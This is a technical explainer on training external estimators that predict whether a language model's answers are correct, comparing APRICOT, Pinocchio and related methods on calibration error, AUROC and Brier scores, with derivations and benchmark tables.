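Even in small clusters, a wrong answer can have a higher expected target than a right one. In a cluster of three, a wrong answer has an expected target of 0.60 if the other two answers each have an expected accuracy of 0.9, while a right answer has an expected target of only 0.53 if the other two each have an expected accuracy of 0.3. Recalibration can't reverse this order.

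Most of APRICOT's clusters contained three questions, so its targets kept some information about each answer. When Ulmer and colleagues compared inputs, using the answer as well as the question raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83 for Vicuna on TriviaQA, but only from 0.71 to 0.72 for GPT-3.5.

Averaging the labels in a cluster also reduces noise. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, its label has a standard deviation of 0.46 around that value. The average of three independent labels with the same probability has a standard deviation of 0.26, which leaves less noise for the estimator to fit. Averaging therefore helps if the answers in a cluster have similar chances of being correct, but otherwise it trains the estimator toward the wrong probabilities.

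Ulmer and colleagues cite a proof by Höltgen and Williamson (2023) that a nearest-neighbour predictor's calibration error approaches zero as the data grow. The proof supports averaging as a way to get calibrated scores, but it doesn't show that those scores will separate right answers from wrong ones. Ulmer and colleagues also describe binary labels as a viable alternative for developers who lack a good embedding model or enough data to form clusters.

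### How class weights distort probabilities

When most answers are correct, a classifier can score well by calling every answer correct. Machine-learning libraries offer class weights to prevent this by making each example of the rarer class count for more. In his doctoral thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, Ulmer (2024) explains that APRICOT's binary version used such weights to offset the imbalance between correct and incorrect answers.

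Let π be the share of correct answers in the training set. Balanced weights multiply the loss on each correct answer by 1/(2π) and the loss on each wrong answer by 1/(2(1 − π)). At π = 0.85 the weights are 0.59 and 3.33, so a wrong answer counts 5.7 times as much as a correct one. Minimising the weighted cross-entropy for a group of answers whose true probability is r gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

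The left side is the odds that the estimator learns, and r/(1 − r) is the true odds. An answer with exactly the average chance of being correct always gets a score of 0.5:

| True probability | Learned at π = 0.55 | Learned at π = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

Weighting suits a classifier that must detect a rare class, but it makes the scores misleading if users read them as probabilities. A developer can correct the scores by multiplying the learned odds by π/(1 − π), where π is the share of training answers that are correct. At π = 0.85, a score of 0.77 has odds of 3.35, which multiplied by 5.67 become 19, or a probability of 0.95. Discarding correct answers or duplicating wrong ones until the two classes are equal in size distorts the probabilities in the same way as weighting.

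The same reasoning gives the general form of the correction that the previous section worked out for one case, in which the target model is more accurate in use than it was on the training questions:

$$\text{odds in use} = \text{odds in training}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}}{1-\pi_{\text{use}}}\times\frac{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}}$$

The correction again assumes that right and wrong answers each look the same in use as in training. A new kind of question can break this assumption.

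### How much the weights explain

Class weights can't account for all of the calibration error in APRICOT's binary version. In an estimator that is otherwise perfectly calibrated, balanced weights move every score in the same direction, and the average score ends up somewhere between the target model's accuracy and 0.5. The calibration error that weights can cause by themselves is therefore at most the distance between the accuracy and 0.5:

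| Target model and dataset | Largest ECE from weights alone | Measured ECE, binary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.14 |

In the first three rows, the weights explain at most half of the measured error. In the last row, the measured error is smaller than the weights should have produced. An estimator with an AUROC of 0.65 that fully fitted the weighted loss would have had a calibration error of at least 0.24, so something else must have moved the actual estimator's scores away from that solution. Memorizing the training labels could explain all four rows, because it pushes scores towards 0 and 1, but Ulmer and colleagues did not test for it.

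APRICOT's whole recipe with cluster targets was better calibrated than the whole recipe with binary labels, but this doesn't show that averaging caused the difference. The missing experiment is to train the same estimator on single labels with unweighted squared error, so that only the targets differ.

### Binary labels with plain cross-entropy

Xiao and colleagues got well-calibrated scores from single labels without averaging or class weights. Their estimator's input is a question, an answer, and then an instruction to reply "yes" if the answer is correct and "no" if it isn't. They trained it with standard cross-entropy on that one word and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They didn't train it to state a percentage because that would have required approximate soft labels (targets between 0 and 1) or resource-intensive training on generated text.

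On about 3,500 held-out MMLU questions, the single-target estimators for eight target models had calibration errors between 0.014 and 0.037, and the multi-target estimator's errors were between 0.014 and 0.030. Calibration error was low even when right answers far outnumbered wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, nearly the same share as GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, and its single-target estimator had a calibration error of 0.016.

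The closest comparison with APRICOT is on TriviaQA, where both projects trained on roughly 10,000 to 12,000 answers per target model. Xiao and colleagues' single-target estimators had calibration errors of 0.015 to 0.034 there, compared with 0.06 and 0.09 for APRICOT with cluster targets. The two projects used different target models, graders and estimators, and Xiao and colleagues' estimator was much larger. The single-target result still shows that a developer doesn't need averaged targets to get calibrated probabilities.

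Recalibrating these scores did little to improve them. Across the eight target models on TriviaQA, temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant, lowered the calibration error by an average of 0.003. Isotonic regression raised it by 0.005 and Platt scaling by 0.013. A correction curve has its own errors, which can outweigh its benefit when the original scores are already close to the observed accuracy.

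### Batch size and the amount of training

Some earlier work blamed cross-entropy for poor calibration after fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues found that batch size, the number of examples that the training program processes before each update of the estimator's weights, had a large effect even with the loss unchanged. They trained single-target estimators for Qwen2.5-7B with eight batch sizes. Accuracy here is the share of answers that the estimator correctly classified as right or wrong:

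| Batch size | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 0.146 |
| 2 | 80.3% | 0.118 |
| 4 | 79.8% | 0.066 |
| 8 | 79.5% | 0.028 |
| 16 | 79.2% | 0.025 |
| 32 | 78.8% | 0.030 |
| 64 | 78.0% | 0.039 |
| 128 | 75.0% | 0.102 |

The main results use a batch size of 16, which gave the best calibration. A batch size of 1 gave the highest accuracy but the worst calibration in the table, so a developer who chose the settings by accuracy alone would get the least reliable probabilities.

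Batch size also changes the number of updates. One pass over 10,000 answers makes 10,000 updates at a batch size of 1, 625 at 16 and 78 at 128. If the learning rate stayed the same, as Xiao and colleagues' standard settings suggest, the smallest batches may have overtrained the estimator and the largest may have undertrained it. A batch size of 16 is therefore a reasonable starting point for a similar setup. A developer with more data or a different learning rate should choose the batch size by measuring the loss on validation answers.

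In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues isolated the effect of the amount of training from that of batch size. They trained estimators for Llama-3.1-8B until the validation loss began to rise, instead of stopping after one pass. The extra training made the estimators better at ranking answers but slightly worse calibrated. The single-target estimator's AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.894 and its calibration error from 0.017 to 0.023. For the multi-target estimator, AUROC rose from 0.890 to 0.912 and calibration error from 0.023 to 0.035.

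Recalibration can remove much of the calibration error caused by a small batch size. At a batch size of 4, spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve to held-out answers, reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.010. At a batch size of 1, isotonic regression reduced it from 0.146 to 0.034. A developer who plans to recalibrate can therefore choose settings that help the predictor rank answers well, then correct its probabilities afterwards. Xiao and colleagues ran this comparison for only one target model, so the best combination may differ for others.

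### Targets from repeated answers

A developer can also ask the target model each question many times and train the predictor to predict the share of correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) this way, using 30 answers to each trivia question. This share estimates the probability that the model will answer that question correctly at the sampling temperature used. Unlike a cluster average, it doesn't mix in the model's performance on other questions.

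The share of correct answers to a question, t, is a natural target for a predictor that sees only the question. Averaging the individual labels into t only changes how they are stored, because the predictor gives the same probability p for every answer to that question. The average cross-entropy over the individual labels is −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), which is exactly the loss for a single target of t.

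Averaging labels across repeated answers loses information that an estimator could use if it reads the answer. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving the correct answer seven times and the same wrong answer three times. The average target is 0.7 for all ten, so the estimator learns to score the wrong answer 0.7 as well. With individual labels, its targets are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. Such pairs are useful in training because they share the same question, so the estimator can reduce its loss only by learning to tell the answers apart. A developer who has collected repeated answers should therefore keep a label for each.

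Estimating each question's success rate from 30 answers gives a standard error of about 0.08 when the true rate is 0.7, but with 12,000 questions it requires generating and grading 360,000 answers. Using five answers per question reduces the total to 60,000 but raises the standard error to 0.20. A developer who can generate and grade only 12,000 answers could use 12,000 questions once each or 400 questions 30 times each. The larger set of questions is usually better, because the estimator has to work on questions it hasn't seen. Repeating questions makes more sense when good questions with known answers are scarce.

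Agreement between repeated answers can serve as a training target that requires no grading. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* derives confidence directly from three measures of agreement between sampled answers. In tests of eleven models on nine reasoning datasets, these measures had lower calibration errors than existing methods that adjust confidence after training. A developer could train an estimator to predict the level of agreement, so users would not have to sample several answers to every new question.

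Such an estimator would learn to give high scores to the repeated errors that Huang and colleagues found in tuned models, because a false answer that the model keeps giving has high agreement. The developer would need graded answers to discover this. Recalibrating on those answers could lower the scores, but it could not separate a repeated error from a correct answer with the same level of agreement.

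## Choosing what the estimator reads and what model it is built on

After choosing a training target, a developer decides what text the estimator reads and what kind of model to build it on. The question indicates how hard the task is for the target model. The answer may match or contradict information the estimator learned in training. The rest of the response, such as its phrasing and any reasoning, may contain signs of a mistake. Researchers measure how much each part helps through ablation, removing it from the input and checking how much worse the estimator performs.

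### Question, answer and full response

Xiao and colleagues trained estimators to judge Llama-3.1-8B's answers to MMLU. Some saw only the question, some saw the question and the letter that the target model chose, and some saw the question and the full response. Accuracy here is the estimator's, not the target model's:

| Input | Accuracy: single-target | Accuracy: multi-target | AUROC: single-target | AUROC: multi-target |
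|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 70.4% | 72.0% | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 74.5% | 78.9% | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 79.2% | 82.0% | 0.857 | 0.890 |

Reading only the question gives the single-target estimator about two-thirds of its AUROC improvement over chance, and the multi-target estimator slightly more. Learning from other models' answers raised the question-only AUROC from 0.735 to 0.781, which shows that part of a question's difficulty is common to many models. In ten MMLU subjects, the target models' accuracies had a standard deviation of less than five percentage points.

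The question-only predictor is 72.0% accurate. That is about 6 points better than calling every answer correct, since Llama-3.1-8B answers about 66% of MMLU questions correctly. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as 22 points above random, which compares it with a coin flip.

Adding the answer letter lets the estimator compare the target model's choice with what it has learned itself. If the question asks for the capital of Australia and the letter stands for Sydney, an estimator that has learned that the capital is Canberra can give the answer a low score. The letter raised accuracy by 7 points in the multi-target version and by 4 points in the single-target one. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that ways of applying knowledge carry over from one target model to another. But the gains in AUROC were almost the same, at 0.071 and 0.075. The difference between the accuracy gains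 may therefore reflect where the scores fell around the 0.5 cut-off more than an improvement in ranking.

Including the full response raised AUROC by another 0.04 to 0.05. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But responses to mathematical questions often included worked reasoning, and an estimator can detect errors in it, so phrasing may account for only part of the gain.

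Ulmer and colleagues found a similar pattern with APRICOT, which ranked answers better when it was given the answer as well as the question. It improved further when the target model had written out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). They had expected the reasoning to expose flaws, although they cite evidence that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. A visible mistake in the reasoning can still help an estimator predict a wrong answer, even if the model didn't rely on that step.

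Adding the target model's stated confidence to APRICOT's input lowered its calibration error in some cases. The estimator then works like a recalibration curve that also depends on the question and answer. It can learn, for example, that a stated confidence of 95% is less reliable on one kind of question than on another.

### Testing whether the estimator uses the answer

An estimator could score well on a mixed test set just by recognising hard questions. Hayes and colleagues tested their estimator, Pinocchio, for this in several ways. Its AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.805 when they left the question field blank, and to 0.795 when they replaced the question with a note marking it as redacted.

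These figures probably overstate how well Pinocchio predicts correctness from the response alone. The researchers changed only the question field, so the prompt still contained the name of the benchmark, and many responses repeat part of the question. But Pinocchio was not trained on blank questions, and an estimator trained without questions might do better.

Comparing answers to the same question is a more direct test. Hayes and colleagues did this with 2,389 graded responses to 397 questions on which the target models disagreed. Within each question, a question-only predictor has an AUROC of 0.5, whereas Pinocchio averaged 0.726, so it does more than recognise hard questions. This average is still well below its AUROC on the full test set.

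Some of that 0.726 could come from knowing which target model is usually right, since the prompt names the model. To check this, the researchers swapped in other models' answers while keeping the original model's name in the prompt. Across 14,687 combinations, Pinocchio's scores predicted the correctness of the swapped-in answers with an AUROC of 0.705. This test pools different questions, so differences in their difficulty may contribute to the result. The estimator might also recognise a strong model from its writing style.

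Pinocchio normally reads at most 800 characters of each response. Hayes and colleagues varied this limit:

| Characters of the response | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.790 |
| 400 | 0.836 |
| 800 | 0.863 |
| 1,600 | 0.869 |
| 3,000 | 0.869 |

The result shows that the response matters, but not whether the effect comes from the answer or its wording. Models often put their final answer after the reasoning, so a short length limit can cut off the answer. A developer whose target model writes long responses should check that truncation doesn't remove the final answer.

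### Hedging and length

Words such as "maybe" and "I think" make a response sound less certain. To see whether Pinocchio relied on them, Hayes and colleagues removed hedge words from all the responses in one test and added them in another. Their paper gives two sets of figures for the change in AUROC:

| Change to the responses | Main text | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge words removed | +0.0015 | +0.0009 |
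| Hedge words added | −0.0185 | −0.0060 |

Both sets show a small effect on ranking. Adding hedge words also lowered the estimated probability of correctness by an average of 0.056. If every score fell by that amount, AUROC would not change, but an answer that scored 0.92 would drop to about 0.86. A system that releases only answers scoring above 0.9 would then withhold that answer because of the added hedge words.

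The removal test covers only explicit hedge words, but a response can also show doubt by listing several possible answers or qualifying its conclusion. The researchers suggest that hedging makes Pinocchio less reliable on the hardest benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with the small effect of hedge words unless other forms of caution matter more.

A response's format may also affect its score. In 68 of 1,953 test cases, Pinocchio gave a correct response a probability below 0.1. Many of these responses were terse or used an unusual format, but nobody reformatted the same answers to see whether their scores would rise.

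Length alone is a weak predictor of correctness. A logistic regression on the log of the token count had an AUROC of about 0.57 on the same test set. For individual target models, the AUROC ranged from 0.50 for Qwen3.5-397B to 0.63 for GPT-5-mini, and it reached 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was not among the training models. Pinocchio did better on every model in these comparisons. It may still use length to some extent, because longer responses can be wrong more often for one model but not for another, and an estimator given the model's name can learn the difference.

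### Naming the target model and the benchmark

Xiao and colleagues tested how much their multi-target estimator benefits from being given the target model's name. They used the version whose input is only the question and the answer letter, because a full response might reveal the model through its style. Training without the name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, but AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Even without the name, the estimator ranked answers better than a single-target estimator with the same input (AUROC 0.810). Most of the AUROC gain from training on several models therefore didn't depend on including the model's name.

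Hayes and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect with full responses. Removing the model's name lowered Pinocchio's AUROC from 0.863 to 0.850, with larger drops on Qwen3.5-397B and on image benchmarks. They leave the name out when the target model is absent from Pinocchio's training data.

The benchmark's name matters more than the model's name. Removing both lowered AUROC to 0.813, a drop about four times as large as that from removing the model's name alone. If the researchers removed the names only at test time, an estimator trained without them might lose less.

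A benchmark's name strongly indicates how difficult its questions are, since the target models' accuracy ranged from 17% on the text version of Humanity's Last Exam to 88% on MMMU. Based on the published accuracies and question counts for the 20 benchmarks, a predictor that scored each answer using only its benchmark's average accuracy would have an AUROC of about 0.75 on the combined test set. This estimate is slightly high because it uses accuracies from the test set.

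Within one benchmark, such a predictor has an AUROC of 0.5. Pinocchio's AUROC within each benchmark averaged 0.793. This average is a better guide to its performance on questions from a single source, although the results for individual benchmarks ranged from 0.557 to 0.958.

Questions from real users don't belong to a benchmark, and Hayes and colleagues' basic code example gives the software the conversation and the response but no benchmark name. The AUROC of 0.813 without names is therefore more relevant to most users than the headline 0.863. Even 0.813 may overstate performance on real users' questions, because an estimator can often identify a familiar benchmark from the format of its questions.

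A developer can include category labels in the estimator's input if those labels will also be available after deployment. For example, a customer-service system might already sort requests into billing, delivery and technical problems. If the training data contains enough graded answers from each category, the estimator can use the category name to help judge how difficult a request is.

### A small encoder

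Developers have built external estimators in four main ways. One uses an encoder, a kind of language model that turns a text into vectors instead of continuing it. APRICOT, by Ulmer and colleagues, uses the encoder DeBERTaV3, and they describe the extra computation per answer as negligible. However, a small encoder has less knowledge to compare the answer with than a larger model does.

### A language model with two possible replies

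Pinocchio and the estimator of Xiao and colleagues are fine-tuned versions of ordinary language models with 8 billion parameters. Pinocchio's prompt contains the benchmark, the target model, the question and the answer, and ends by asking whether the answer is correct, with "(i)" for no and "(ii)" for yes. The model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The estimate uses only the logits of the two permitted replies:

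$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{z_{ii}}}{e^{z_i}+e^{z_{ii}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{ii}-z_i)}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for "no" and $z_{ii}$ is the logit for "yes". The estimate depends only on the difference between them. It is 0.5 if they are equal, 0.88 if "yes" is 2 higher, and 0.98 if "yes" is 4 higher.

Both groups trained their models with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In Pinocchio, these matrices make up less than 1% of the parameters. Training took two to three hours on four GPUs. Pinocchio also accepts images, and for text-only questions it receives a plain grey image so that the input always has the same form.

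Hayes and colleagues compared several ways of getting a score from trained estimators on a validation set:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logits of the two replies | 0.859 |
| Five passes with parts of the network randomly switched off | 0.859 |
| Asking the estimator to write a probability | 0.749 |
| Small classifier on the estimator's hidden states | 0.878 |
| Hidden states and logits together | 0.884 |

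Asking for a written probability worked much worse than reading the logits. The classifier on hidden states was the best single method, but the researchers point out that it requires access to the estimator's internals. This is rarely a problem for a developer who trains and runs the estimator, because black-box access limits only what can be read from the target model.

### A prompted model with graded examples

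A developer who can't fine-tune a model can put graded examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues used a small embedding model to find the five training examples most similar to the new question and response. The prompt showed each example with its correctness label, then asked the model to analyse the new response and give a percentage. They compared this with the same prompt without examples, and with their fine-tuned multi-target estimator:

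| Estimator | AUROC: Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC: Gemma3-27B | ECE: Llama-3.1-8B | ECE: Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no examples | 0.805 | 0.738 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3-8B, five examples | 0.785 | 0.726 | 0.166 | 0.155 |
| Qwen3-32B, no examples | 0.833 | 0.725 | 0.161 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-32B, five examples | 0.862 | 0.796 | 0.103 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.890 | 0.865 | 0.023 | 0.029 |

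The examples helped the 32-billion-parameter model but slightly worsened the smaller model's ranking. Even with examples, the larger model ranked answers worse than the fine-tuned model, which has a quarter as many parameters. Recalibration could reduce the larger model's calibration error but wouldn't close the gap in ranking.

The prompted model was also about 20 times slower than the fine-tuned one, at 2.6 seconds per answer compared with 0.125 seconds. It reads a longer input and writes out an analysis, whereas the fine-tuned model reads its input once and generates no text. At these speeds, the 3,511 test answers take about two and a half hours with the prompted model and 7.3 minutes with the fine-tuned one. The prompted run cost more than training a single-target estimator. The main advantage of prompting is that a developer can update the examples without retraining.

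### A simple classifier on measured features

The estimator doesn't have to be a language model. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, trained a logistic regression on measurements of how much the target model's answers change. They collected five answers under each of five conditions:

1. The prompt stays the same, but the method of generating the answer varies.
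2. Translation software turns the text into French and back, which paraphrases it.
3. Sentences containing names appear in a different order.
4. One sentence containing a name appears several times.
5. Common words such as "the" and "are" are missing.

If the prompt included a passage, they changed the passage; otherwise, they changed the question. For each condition, they counted the different meanings among the answers and measured the average word overlap between them, which gave ten features. For responses of at least two sentences, they added another feature by splitting the response in two and using a separate model to measure whether the parts contradicted each other.

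With 1,000 labelled examples, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on four question-answering datasets with four target models. It beat every other tested method in all 16 comparisons. On summaries, its AUROC was lower, between 0.57 and 0.77. Judging by the logistic regression's weights, the most useful feature on TriviaQA was the word overlap between answers to the unchanged prompt. On SQuAD, which asks about a given passage, it was the overlap after reordering the sentences. The classifier transferred well between target models on the same dataset.

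The question-answering results may be somewhat inflated. Pedapati and colleagues labelled an answer correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded a threshold, and their features include word overlap between answers. A long answer can have low overlap with a short reference even if it is right, and long answers that are worded differently can have low overlap with each other. The classifier could then predict the label partly from the answers' style.

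The classifier also needs 25 answers from the target model for each question. Using three answers per condition reduces the total to 15, which lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. One of the eleven features checks for contradictions and requires no additional answers. The other ten measure the target model's consistency, so, like repeated sampling, they miss errors that the model repeats.

Pedapati and colleagues also tried adding the prompt's token IDs as features. This helped little and sometimes made the results worse, possibly because it added hundreds of features and led to overfitting. A logistic regression can't extract a sentence's meaning from a list of token IDs. The target model's accuracy on the most similar past questions would be a more suitable feature, because it would give the classifier information about difficulty without another call to the target model.

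### Cost and access

| Type of estimator | What it reads | Extra calls to the target model | Computation for each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder | Question and answer | None | One pass through a small model |
| Fine-tuned language model | Question and response, often with labels | None | One pass, about 0.1 seconds with 8 billion parameters |
| Prompted model with examples | Question, response and five graded examples | None | A search and a written analysis, 2.6 seconds with 32 billion parameters |
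| Classifier on consistency features | Many answers to the same or altered prompts | About 25 | Comparisons between answers, then a very cheap classifier |

The first three can score any answer the target model has already produced, including logged answers from a model that is no longer available. The classifier on consistency features can't score those logged answers unless someone collected the additional answers at the time. Adding stated confidence to any of these estimators requires asking the target model for it, either in the original prompt or in another call.

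### How large the estimator needs to be

Hayes and colleagues found almost no benefit from a larger estimator. They report the average AUROC on held-out answers from four of the target models used in training:

| Parameters | Base model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | Qwen3.5, text only | 0.861 |
| 2 billion | Qwen3-VL | 0.857 |
| 4 billion | Qwen3-VL | 0.863 |
| 8 billion | Qwen3-VL | 0.859 |

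The smallest model comes from a different family, and the researchers tested it only on text, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others. Comparing the three Qwen3-VL models is fairer, and their scores differ by at most 0.006. A small model is much easier to run. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of the 0.8-billion-parameter model take up 1.6 gigabytes, while the largest model's take up 16.

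This is surprising if the estimator's own knowledge matters, since larger models generally know more. Xiao and colleagues did find a benefit from size when they trained Gemma3 models to judge MMLU responses. The table gives each estimator's accuracy:

| Target model | 4-billion estimator | 12-billion estimator | 27-billion estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 68.7% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 77.2% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
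| Gemma3-27B | 79.4% | 81.2% | 82.5% |

Question difficulty may explain the disagreement. MMLU contains many questions that a larger model can answer and a smaller one can't, so a larger estimator can spot more wrong answers. Pinocchio's benchmarks include many questions that much stronger models get wrong, and an 8-billion-parameter estimator has little advantage over a 2-billion-parameter one on questions that neither can answer. Pinocchio's low AUROC on two specialist science benchmarks, 0.653 on GPQA and 0.671 on ChemBench, fits this explanation. However, Hayes and colleagues caution that their results don't show whether a lack of knowledge or something else causes such differences.

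The benchmark names may also hide the effect of the estimator's size, because even a very small estimator can learn that answers to Humanity's Last Exam are usually wrong, and this kind of information accounts for much of the AUROC on the combined test set. Averaging over 20 benchmarks could also hide a benefit of larger estimators that appears on only a few.

To separate these explanations, a researcher could train small and large estimators on the same MMLU answers, without benchmark names, and test each with and without the target model's answer. If size helps because it adds knowledge, the larger estimator should have a clear advantage only when it sees the answer. Until this is tested, a small estimator is a sensible first choice for questions that are too hard for any affordable estimator to answer. For easier questions, a larger one is worth testing.

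## Comparing the estimator with the target model's own confidence

Training an estimator takes thousands of graded answers, while asking the target model how sure it is takes one extra request, so the estimator is worth building only if it does clearly better. Xiao et al. and Hayes et al. report large advantages over the target models' own confidence, and APRICOT also ranked answers better than stated percentages did. In all three studies, the researchers who built the estimator also chose and ran the methods it was compared with.

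### What a fair comparison requires

1. Both methods score the same answers.
2. The test questions are absent from the estimator's training data.
3. The evaluator recalibrates both sets of scores on the same graded answers and keeps those answers out of the test.
4. The target model's confidence comes from the best of several prompts, chosen on validation answers.
5. The results cover each kind of question separately as well as the whole test.

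Recalibrating the target model's stated confidence matters because the estimator has learned from labels how often the target model is wrong, while the raw confidence hasn't been adjusted using those labels. Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so a developer with thousands of labels can easily set aside enough for it. Without recalibration, a test can't distinguish confidence that is uninformative from confidence that is merely too high.

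The labels allow another simple baseline, a lookup table that gives each answer the target model's average accuracy on that kind of question. An estimator that predicts correctness no better than this table has learned little of use.

### Pinocchio and stated confidence

Hayes and colleagues compared Pinocchio with several alternatives on 1,953 answers to held-out questions. They measured stated confidence by showing each target model the question and its own answer, and asking it to reply with only a number from 0 to 100. They recalibrated this number with Platt scaling and with isotonic regression, and also combined it with response length in a logistic regression. They fitted these corrections on half of the data, but appear to have left Pinocchio's scores unchanged.

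| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, raw | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Response length | 0.566 | 0.237 | 0.028 |
| Stated confidence and length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio ranks the answers much better than the alternatives. The 95% confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.847 to 0.879, and the interval for the best alternative runs from 0.624 to 0.673. The advantage also holds for each target model. For GPT-5-mini, Pinocchio's AUROC is 0.886, compared with 0.693 for the best version of stated confidence. The corresponding figures are 0.858 and 0.658 for GPT-5.2, and 0.835 and 0.659 for Qwen3.5-397B.

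Pinocchio has a lower calibration error than the target model's raw stated confidence, but three times the error of that confidence after Platt scaling. A user who only needs confidence to match accuracy on average could therefore recalibrate the stated confidence and skip the estimator. Pinocchio still has the better Brier score, because that score also depends on how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones.

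### How the three scores fit together

The Brier score has three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \pi(1-\pi) - \text{separation} + \text{miscalibration}$$

Here π is the share of correct answers. Separation measures how much accuracy varies between groups of answers with different scores, and miscalibration is the average squared gap between score and accuracy. In this test, 53.4% of the answers were correct, so always predicting 0.534 gives a Brier score of 0.249. The ECE is the average gap before squaring, so its square gives a minimum for miscalibration. Separation then follows from the published Brier score:

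| Method | Separation | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.534 | 0 | 0 | 0.249 |
| Stated confidence, raw | 0.012 | 0.089 | 0.326 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.231 |
| Pinocchio | 0.096 | 0.011 | 0.164 |

Raw stated confidence does worse than a constant prediction because it is far too high. Recalibration removes nearly all of that error, but the recalibrated scores do little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When answers are grouped by recalibrated score, each group's accuracy typically differs from the overall average by about 13 percentage points (the square root of separation), compared with about 31 points for Pinocchio's scores. This extra separation improves Pinocchio's Brier score far more than its calibration error worsens it.

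Recalibrating Pinocchio would make the comparison fairer. In a separate test on the same three target models, Hayes and colleagues recalibrated it with Platt scaling, using 100 graded answers per model, and its average calibration error fell from 0.103 to 0.064. They didn't recalibrate it on the larger set of labels they used for stated confidence.

Chance also contributes to these small errors, because the accuracy in each bin varies from sample to sample even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. If the scores spread evenly over 15 bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.03 with 1,953 answers and 0.05 with 550, roughly the number of answers per model in the recalibration test. Chance could therefore explain much of the remaining 0.064, but not most of the original 0.107.

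The ECE of 0.009 after isotonic recalibration is lower than expected on new data. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor with scores in only two equal groups would have an expected ECE of about 0.013 on 1,953 answers. Raw and Platt-scaled confidence also have exactly the same AUROC, which suggests the test included the answers used for fitting. If so, the recalibrated rows look slightly better calibrated than they are, but the gap in ranking would change little.

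### Which models the figures describe

The 1,953 answers appear to come only from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, the three weaker target models in Pinocchio's training set. For the other four, Hayes and colleagues report only a comparison with response length:

| Target model | AUROC: Pinocchio | AUROC: length | ECE: Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.852 | 0.575 | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.852 | 0.598 | 0.141 |
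| Claude Opus 5 | 0.859 | 0.607 | 0.129 |
| Kimi 3 | 0.862 | 0.600 | 0.134 |

Pinocchio ranks these models' answers about as well as it ranks the others'. But newer models may state their confidence more accurately, and the paper doesn't show how much of Pinocchio's advantage over stated confidence would remain. A developer who uses one of these models should run the stated-confidence test before training an estimator.

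*Pinocchio* is a preprint, and its tables combine results from different versions of the estimator and different sets of answers. It reports AUROCs of both 0.766 and 0.616 on the text version of Humanity's Last Exam, and both 0.958 and 0.995 on LiveBench. The calibration error is 0.023 on an internal validation set, 0.107 in the main comparison and 0.131 across the four newer models. The benchmark table lists 898 text answers, but comparisons on the "text-only subset" use 1,376 or 1,718.

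The main result probably comes from the 8-billion-parameter version of the estimator, although the main table's caption describes its estimator as the released one. The software package downloads a 0.8-billion-parameter model that handles only text, and more than half of the answers in the benchmark table concern images. Users of the package may therefore not get the same score.

None of these discrepancies is large enough to close an AUROC gap of more than 0.2, but they make differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the paper's tables hard to interpret.

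### Results within a benchmark

As estimated in the previous section, a lookup table of benchmark accuracies would reach an AUROC of about 0.75 on Pinocchio's full test set, which is higher than any version of stated confidence in the main comparison. Pinocchio could learn these accuracies in training, but the target models had no record of them when they stated their confidence.

A fairer comparison would be with a logistic regression that combines stated confidence with the benchmark's name. It should score at least about 0.75, because the name alone gives about that score. Pinocchio's lead would then be at most about 0.11, compared with 0.21 over the best alternative that Hayes and colleagues tested.

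Within single benchmarks, where this advantage disappears, Pinocchio's average AUROC of 0.793 hides wide differences:

| Benchmark | Answers | Share correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 91 | 64% | 0.958 |
| MathVista | 116 | 40% | 0.944 |
| SimpleQA | 120 | 21% | 0.773 |
| GPQA | 90 | 71% | 0.653 |
| CharXiv | 118 | 68% | 0.651 |
| MMMU | 66 | 88% | 0.630 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with images | 58 | 19% | 0.557 |

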